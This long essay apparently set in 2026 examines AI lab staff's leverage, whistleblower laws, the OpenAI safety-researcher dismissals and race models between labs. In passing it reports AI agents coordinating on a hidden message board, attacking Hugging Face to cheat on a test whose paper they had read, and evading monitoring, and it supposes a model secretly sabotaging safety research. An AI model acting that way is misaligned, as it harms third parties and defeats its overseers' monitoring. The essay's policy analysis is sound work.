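| OpenAI | 330 | 3% | Agreed that the world may one day need to pace AI, and offered to help develop the tools |
| Google | 191 | 2% of Google DeepMind's | Did not immediately comment |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Declined to comment |

6abc reported Google's and Meta's responses in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The total had risen to 1,324 within days, according to Willison (2026).

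Many signatories were senior. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Saachi Jain, Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Joe Carlsmith also signed. Their support made the statement harder to dismiss. But the statement is poor evidence of what staff can win from their bosses, because many of the bosses agreed with it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already called, on 4 June, for a way to coordinate a global pause. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the campaign, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

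Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was "softpedaling". He pointed out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once. Zvi agreed that the statement understates the danger, but thought that fewer people would have signed a stronger one. He is probably right, since even someone who thinks a slowdown is premature, or an executive who would never have agreed to one, could sign the statement as written.

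The US government, which was supposed to act, has shown little enthusiasm for doing so. In September President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes", though Brockman and five other technology executives later signed a voluntary safety agreement with him. State politicians were more receptive. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind the state AI safety laws urged the labs to pace development together. They were reacting to models going rogue, so they might have written the letter even without the employees' statement.

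The statement may have mattered more for what employees learned about one another. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher who had worried alone could now see the names of hundreds of colleagues, including people at rival companies. Knowing this makes later action easier, even if the statement changed no company's plans.

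### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Some employees wanted a more lasting organisation. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to a *New York Times* article that The Irish Times republished. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition in September, two days after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. She encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

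That week, staff at several labs urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Amodei published a long essay arguing that the industry must slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

The sequence suggests that staff had some influence, but it doesn't show that the coalition did. Coxon's resignation had made news around the world, and members of Congress were calling for investigations. Both chief executives had spoken publicly about the dangers long before. Above all, Altman's offer depended on what his rivals did, so he could make it without committing OpenAI to slow down alone. The companies also worried that an agreement among themselves might break competition law.

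The coalition is too new to have much of a record. A permanent group could do things that an open letter can't, such as keeping track of a company's promises and asking about them a year later. Google's employees might have benefited from such a group in 2025.

### When staff want the opposite

Employees' strongest display of power at an AI company was against its board. In November 2023, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman, and they succeeded within days. The 2026 statement contained no threat, and only about one in thirty employees signed it.

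In 2023 OpenAI's employees had every source of bargaining power, including Microsoft's offer of jobs, and they stood to make money if Altman returned. A long pause in development would probably lower the value of their shares, so demanding one would go against their financial interests.

The threat to leave for a competitor would also work less well for safety. A rival's offer makes the threat believable, but accepting it defeats the purpose, because researchers who object to a dangerous model may build something similar at the new company. Those who wanted Altman back needed only to persuade their own colleagues, whereas safety-minded staff need support at several companies at once or must be willing to leave the industry.

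Giving staff more power won't always make a company safer. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halted a profitable model, employees might support the decision, as many now seem more worried than in 2023. But they might also side with the chief executive again. Before relying on their support, directors and safety leads would need to know what employees think about that particular model, and whether they would still think so if halting it cost them money.

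### What happens as AI does more of the work

Researchers have power because companies need them, but companies are trying to reduce that need. Lehane wrote that OpenAI aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, and in an October securities filing it put the September figure at over 90%. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If the share of research and development that Claude led kept growing by the same number of percentage points each month, it would pass half in about February 2027.

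These figures give staff a reason to act soon. Once AI can do most of a researcher's job, losing that researcher hurts the company less. L in the formula above then falls, and so does the most that staff can hope to win. Many researchers expect the danger of losing control to grow sharply when AI begins to improve itself, which is also when employees could have the least bargaining power.

The argument for waiting is that engineers can remain hard to replace even if Claude writes the code. If they still decide what it should do and check the results, each remaining engineer is responsible for more of the company's output, and losing one could hurt the company more than before. A smaller group can also agree more easily on what to demand. And staff who use up their influence now, on a threat that few colleagues support, may have none left when there is better evidence of danger. Many researchers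 came together only after the Hugging Face attack, and a worse incident might bring in many more.

The second argument is plausible for the few people who direct the research, but much less so for the hundreds of others who signed the July statement. Companies can also choose whom to keep in a small group, and they are unlikely to choose the people who organised the last petition. Even the senior researchers' advantage lasts only until AI can both direct research and carry it out.

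Most employees who want to influence their company should therefore probably act early and ask for things that will outlast their own power. An executive's promise may not last that long, as Google's employees discovered, but a law is harder to withdraw. Illinois will begin to require its audits in January 2028, and Anthropic will have to undergo them even if a petition from its staff would put little pressure on it by then.

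## When telling outsiders lowers the risk

An insider who can't persuade her company may still know of a danger that outsiders don't know about. If she tells a regulator, a journalist or the public, someone with more power may step in. Several things have to go right first, and much depends on whom she tells and what she says.

### Four kinds of disclosure

People use "whistleblowing" for acts with quite different legal and practical effects:

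- In authorised publication, the company approves what its staff reveal. Anthropic's sabotage risk report is an example.
- In a protected report, an employee tells an authority that the law specifies, such as a state attorney general, and the law forbids the company to punish her for it.
- In a leak, somebody passes on confidential information without permission, usually to a journalist.
- In a general public warning, an insider says that the danger is serious without revealing any secrets. Evan Hubinger's post about the chance of extinction was a warning of this kind.

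Companies can gain by blurring these distinctions. In July 2026 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta about allegations that it had maligned employees as "leakers" for raising concerns about child safety. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces his letter, which cites a claim that Meta had fired two people for secretly helping his committee. Grassley considers what they did lawful, and if he is right, Meta's label made a protected report sound like theft.

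### What has to go right

A disclosure can prevent a disaster only if the insider recognises the danger, has evidence that will convince someone else, can share it legally or is willing to break the law, and reaches somebody who can act in time. Some insiders do leak illegally, but few people will risk losing their job or being sued.

Suppose an insider has a 50% chance of recognising a danger. If she does, she has a 60% chance of having good evidence, then a 50% chance of being free to share it, and then a 20% chance of reaching someone who can act in time. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. A whistleblower law that always left her free to share her evidence would double this to 6%. A regulator able to act in time in 80% of cases would quadruple it to 12%, without any change in the law. If nobody could act in time, the chance would be zero.

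The OpenAI responders who found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026 could have proved that it existed, but they saw nothing they needed to report, so no whistleblower law would have helped.

The leak about GPT-4o's rushed safety tests came too late to affect the model's release. Grassley cited the *Washington Post*'s story in a letter to Sam Altman, and five other senators also wrote to ask how OpenAI would meet its safety commitments, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). But OpenAI's testers were still short of time the following April.

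### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. They had 60 days to sign a release or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements, saying it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees.

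A promise not to disparage a company is much broader than a promise to keep its secrets, because it can stop someone from giving even a general warning based on public facts. OpenAI asked for this promise from departing employees, who otherwise had the most freedom to speak because they no longer had a job there to lose.

That July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protects employees' right to raise concerns with any government agency. Grassley's staff asked for the agreements twice that month, but the Press Herald reports that OpenAI had not yet supplied them when he wrote to Altman on 1 August.

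### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

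- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that employees have already earned
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

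The last demand would protect some leaks, but only as a last resort.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. They could reply that they were protesting against the agreements that stopped them from giving details. But without details, OpenAI had no specific accusation to answer, and a spokesperson simply said that the company was proud of its safety record, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). General warnings are usually lawful because they contain no secrets, but leaving out confidential details also makes them easy to dismiss.

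### What California's law protects

California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, extended this protection to reports of some dangers that break no law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the new protection depends on the employee's job.

Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of SB 53 itself. For example, a large developer breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risks or doesn't follow its own safety framework. This makes frameworks more binding than they were as voluntary policies. The company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish a justification for any significant change.

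Only "covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger when the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety groups such as METR.

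It is unclear which employees the law covers. On a broad reading, it covers everyone who works on information security, but a court might limit it to the few people who study catastrophic risks. AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models, but contractors have no protection unless a court treats them as employees. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill covered contractors and that lawmakers later removed them.

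Catastrophic risk also has a demanding definition: a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's control, but nobody can calculate how many people such a model would hurt. LawAI fears that employees will stay silent because they can't tell whether their concerns meet the threshold. A worried responder on 27 June would have needed a reason to think that agents leaving one another notes could lead to dozens of casualties.

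Companies have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Even if the message board had counted as an incident, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the agents began attacking Hugging Face.

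The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. She can seek damages and a court order, and once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove that it would have punished her without the report.

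SB 53 helps employees speak, but the officials who receive their reports may be unable to do much. LawAI finds that the emergency office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law.

The law's internal channel may be more useful. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously and must update them monthly on the company's response. Officers and directors must receive summaries at least quarterly, though Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that this requirement doesn't apply to anyone the report accuses. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2023, when they relied on two of the chief executive's colleagues for evidence against him. But quarterly summaries may come too late, since only two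 weeks passed between the alert about the message board and the attack on Hugging Face.

### Other laws and bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Under that deadline, a report about an incident discovered on 27 June would have been due on 30 June, well before the attack. New York's general whistleblower law is also broader than California's, because it covers contractors and lets people report a danger to the public even if the danger is legal and threatens only one person. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California's rules apply to many of the people who know most.

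Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits beginning in 2028. Auditors could find a danger without any employee risking her career to report it.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of that act. The directive also allows people to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent, which comes close to the last demand in the "Right to Warn" letter. But it protects reports of violations, so an employee worried about a lawful danger may still have no protection.

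The United States has no federal law for AI whistleblowers. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would let employees and contractors report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass. Grassley tried again in late September by asking for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

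Congress could also remove some existing protections. A draft package from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would replace the California, New York and Illinois safety laws with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package contains its own whistleblower protections, so insiders could gain or lose depending on the final wording.

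### Whether anyone has used the protections

Nobody is publicly known to have stopped a dangerous model by making a protected report. This isn't strong evidence that the laws have failed, because SB 53 is less than a year old and a successful report might stay confidential.

People who say they suffered for raising concerns are easier to find. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in California in 2026, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and biases of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody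 can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company learns from it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI later said that they had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators.

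All three dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

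Balesni also worked on the investigation. He says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

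On 8 October, safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to the company's directors and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives.

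OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was. Zvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for withholding the details, though he says most outside commentators believe the researchers.

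Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside auditors. In November, however, OpenAI announced on-site assessments by METR and three other organisations. This is evidence against OpenAI wanting to get rid of METR, but it doesn't show why the company fired the people who had worked with METR most closely.

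SB 53 might protect Korbak's warnings to managers, if he had reason to think that losing the ability to monitor agents created a catastrophic risk. It probably doesn't protect his conversations with METR's staff, because METR isn't an authority under the law. His legal position would therefore depend on whether the warnings or the conversations led to his dismissal, and he and OpenAI disagree about that.

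Whatever OpenAI's reason was, its remaining staff now know that three colleagues lost their jobs, at least two of them apparently over contacts with outsiders. Employees who don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong will probably avoid such contacts, even those the company would have allowed. Clear rules would help and would take OpenAI little effort.

### The case for keeping secrets

Keeping some information secret protects the public. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the company's safeguards. A detailed account of a flaw in a monitoring system might help a hacker or an AI agent exploit it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the published paper on the test they were trying to cheat on.

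A Senate bill introduced in September would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet their staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would also have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about any acute risk to national security. Companies could therefore have to watch their employees more closely and disclose more to the Pentagon.

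Confidentiality also helps people argue honestly. A safety researcher is more likely to write down her worst fears about a model if she doesn't expect them to end up in a newspaper, and her managers are more likely to admit that they share them.

Leaks can damage safety work even when the leaker means well. A company that can't identify the source may restrict everyone's access, which would hurt safety staff most because they need to look into many other teams' projects. Suspicion alone can also do harm. In their letter, the three researchers felt the need to deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on new, harder-to-monitor OpenAI model designs.

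Nobody has measured how much companies hide from their own safety staff after a leak. If a leak lowered the chance of recognising the next danger from 50% to 40%, the 3% in the earlier example would fall to 2.4%. That loss would be worth accepting to expose a serious and immediate danger, but not to embarrass an executive. An insider who knows of a specific danger therefore usually has good reason to tell the board or the attorney general before a journalist, unless there is no time.

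### Outsiders whom the company invites

Invited auditors can see confidential material without anyone leaking it. They also bring their own expertise, so they may recognise a danger that the staff have grown used to. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research six days' access at its offices after the Hugging Face attack. The researchers revealed far more about the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour than the public would otherwise have known.

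METR reported in October that a longer review had found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations of its most capable models. This is one of the clearest cases of a company fixing a weakness after outsiders learned about it, and it required no leak or lawsuit.

Anthropic moved before OpenAI towards embedded auditors, who work inside a company but answer to an outside organisation. On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Embedded auditors can notice problems as they develop, whereas a visitor who comes after an incident mostly reconstructs what went wrong. Embedded auditors can also talk to worried employees every day, so those employees may not need to contact anyone outside the building.

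But auditors depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI excluded its own handling of the Hugging Face incident from METR's first investigation. A company can also end the arrangement if it dislikes what the auditors publish, and LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation organisations from retaliation. Auditors also need employees who can explain the company's systems and feel safe doing so. If the people who talk to auditors lose their jobs, the auditors may learn much less even if they keep their access to the company.

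### Losing control without the public knowing

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, argues that voluntary access isn't enough. He thinks competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, so governments should consider managing how fast AI improves. But he argues that they won't find the political will to do that while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the labs. Benton warns that, in the worst case, a company could lose control of its systems, or its AI could begin improving itself explosively, "without the public ever knowing".

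He therefore wants companies to disclose how quickly their models are improving and how close they are to building AI that improves itself. He also wants stricter rules for reporting incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks that companies meet them.

Events in the summer of 2026 support much of this. OpenAI's agents had been trading messages since May, but the public heard nothing about OpenAI's part until 21 July. If the agents had never broken into another company, the public might never have heard about it. People wouldn't have learned much through California law either. The state requires developers to submit summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, but these summaries are confidential, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Officials may therefore know about a danger that the public doesn't, though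 they can learn only what the company has noticed and written down.

Outsiders can't always rely on victims' complaints to learn about a serious loss of control. Hugging Face detected the attack by itself but couldn't tell whose model was responsible. Some failures would also have no outside victims at first. For example, a model could secretly sabotage its company's safety research for months, and by the time it did any visible damage, outsiders might be unable to help.

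Public knowledge is less certain to produce the political will Benton hopes for. President Trump refused to slow AI down after a summer of alarming news. Companies and states seem to respond faster to publicity. It probably helped widen OpenAI's September pause, and California later sued the company.

Benton's demand for near-miss reports is the easiest to test against the events of June. Under a strict enough rule, OpenAI would have had to report the message board while its agents were still only exchanging notes. State officials would then have had at most two weeks to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests.

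## Whether caution at one company lowers the total risk

If Californian officials had persuaded OpenAI to stop its hacking tests in July 2026, the other frontier labs would have continued their own work. An insider who makes one company safer reduces the total risk only if the company's rivals don't take on enough extra risk to cancel the gain.

### How rivals can cancel the gain

Displacement is the rise in risk from other companies when one company slows down or takes more care. Customers may switch to a rival, and investors and researchers may follow. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its customers promised to switch. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good to slow AI's ability to improve itself, but that everyone could end up less safe if "the least cautious actors" caught up, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*.

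In the earlier illustration, one company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and all the others together have an independent 30% chance, so the world's total risk is 37%. If the company halves its own risk by delaying a model, the total falls to 33.5%. But if the delay lets the others take more risk, and theirs rises to 33%, the total is 36.35% and less than a fifth of the reduction remains. If the others' risk rises above about 33.7%, the total is higher than it was before the delay.

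Rivals can also add to the gain by copying whatever made the company safer. If that cut their risk to 27%, the total risk would fall to 30.65%, a reduction nearly twice as large as the company could achieve alone.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Anthropic didn't pause when OpenAI did in August, but there is no public evidence that it sped up to take advantage.

### A model of the race

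*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how dangerous a race to build the first powerful AI would be if every team acted in its own interest. Each of n teams has a random level of ability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

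A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the team's hostility to the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings a benefit of ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and that victory is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the cost equals the benefit, which happens when:

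s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1. At that value, giving up all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
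| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility make every column worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, similarly shows that an industry puts more of its resources into speed when those resources are split among more companies.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it cuts them too. When hostility between teams is low, though, it can be safer for every team to know everyone's ability than for each to know only its own.

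Several of these assumptions fit AI companies badly. In the model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, but a real company in third place could also lose control of its AI. Teams in the model choose their precautions once, while real companies release AI models every few months and react to one another. The model treats precautions as only slowing a team down, but the faults that made GPT-6.1 Astra unsafe also made it a worse product, so fixing such faults can help a company compete. The model also assumes that all teams fear disaster equally, but the people who run AI companies differ widely in how much they fear it.

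### Whether one pause leads to another

A company's pause may be pointless if its rivals would cause a catastrophe anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the catastrophe would hurt every company in the race equally. However terrible it would be, it then doesn't affect any company's choice between waiting and going ahead, so they all race as if it couldn't happen.

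In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a less bleak result by letting companies watch each other and change speed. In their model, two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race if the danger is low enough and hold back out of self-interest if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

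Holding back becomes harder when firms can hide their best models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their model, a team can use what it knows only to judge how careful it can be without losing, because each team moves once. When firms move repeatedly, a firm can also see that its rival is holding back and do the same. Frontier labs do move repeatedly, so the newer result is probably the better guide to whether they should open up to outside evaluators, although it covers only two firms and there are at least five serious competitors.

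Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) suppose that each firm suspects its rival is the kind that never stops. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never. With a lot of trust, two reasonable firms almost always stop. So a firm that wrongly distrusts a reasonable rival can help cause the race it fears. Much of the argument over Anthropic is about whether its rivals are reasonable.

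### Karnofsky's case for a careful company at the frontier

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Carlsmith left to join Anthropic, and joined Anthropic himself in 2025. In an interview with Wiblin that July, he said that too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks, or perhaps don't care about them. He therefore rejects the idea that AI companies would all like to slow down and are only waiting for one another. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects the people unconcerned about the risks would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the slower pace, but thinks their absence would be bad overall.

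Karnofsky argues that a careful company needs competitive models to do three things. The first is to develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, such as the filters Anthropic uses to make it harder to trick Claude into breaking its rules. The second is to attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to do the same. The third is to study its own powerful models and publish what it finds.

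Karnofsky compares this strategy with campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded to improve the lives of hens. Activists asked grocers and fast food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and once a few had agreed, others quickly followed. He estimates that companies kept about half of the pledges, perhaps more. The campaigns worked because the change was cheap. By the same reasoning, rivals would copy an inexpensive filter but not a six-month pause. Karnofsky agrees that only government policy could reduce the risk from AI to a low level.

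Karnofsky isn't a neutral witness. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in its success.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, her brother Dario Amodei (2026) describes how the pressure on rivals works. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters.

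The best recent example of copying is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators, made the same day Anthropic announced its own. Zvi thinks neither company has fully kept its promise, because giving outsiders the same access as employees is expensive and exposes trade secrets. If he is right, OpenAI did copy Anthropic, but it copied a weaker practice than the one Anthropic had announced.

### Zarkesh's letter

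Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic around September 2026, thinks the company's distrust of its rivals has made everyone less safe. He published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese account of Business Insider's report on the letter, he argues that Anthropic keeps advancing AI capabilities largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He worries that this gives the company an ongoing reason to think badly of its competitors, particularly Altman and OpenAI, because it would lose much of its justification for racing if OpenAI turned out to be trustworthy.

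Zarkesh also thinks the Race to the Top has failed, because Anthropic doesn't talk to the other companies enough. He says it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence. He complains, for example, that Amodei gave a single sentence in his second essay to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more, and Anthropic's staff to get to know people at other companies.

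He still praises Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it has made for safety. He also accepts that Anthropic had reasons to distrust OpenAI. He once thought OpenAI was careless about some risks himself, though he now believes he was too prejudiced against Altman.

In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, Karnofsky believes that some of Anthropic's rivals will never stop, while Zarkesh believes that Anthropic underestimates the most important one. OpenAI's record in 2026 partly supports both views. It paused training at considerable cost and held back a finished model, which a company that never stops would not have done. But it also released a model that its testers couldn't vouch for.

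Even if Zarkesh is right about OpenAI, Anthropic also has to consider Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies. It wouldn't learn whether those companies would slow down by improving its relations with OpenAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic make most of the world's strongest models, and an understanding between them could remove a lot of the pressure to hurry. Talking also requires little of Anthropic, so it could take Zarkesh's advice without accepting his whole argument.

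### Whether Anthropic does more good than harm

Suppose Anthropic is the company with the 10% risk in the illustrative figures. If it closed and the others' risk stayed at 30%, the total would fall from 37% to 30%. So Anthropic lowers the total only if the others' risk would have been above 37% without it, which means its example, research and political work must remove more than seven points of their risk. If Anthropic's own risk were 5%, these efforts would have to remove more than 3.5 points.

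Carlsmith thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harm. A frontier company is unusually well placed to set good industry practices, study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, share what it finds and argue for the right regulations or pauses. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than most to do so, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

But Carlsmith points out a weakness in this thought experiment. Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, and some might be making OpenAI or Google safer, while others might be working for a government or a non-profit. Anthropic's researchers have also sped up the field, and he includes Amodei's work on the early GPT models that led to ChatGPT. Some evidence suggests that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. Carlsmith thinks the company's reluctance was real, since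 it made sacrifices to hold back, but it later changed course.

Like Karnofsky, Carlsmith doubts that leaving the race would persuade everyone else to leave, because some companies seem determined to continue regardless of what others do. He thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might build it anyway. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out alone and put all its effort into advocacy or freely shared safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

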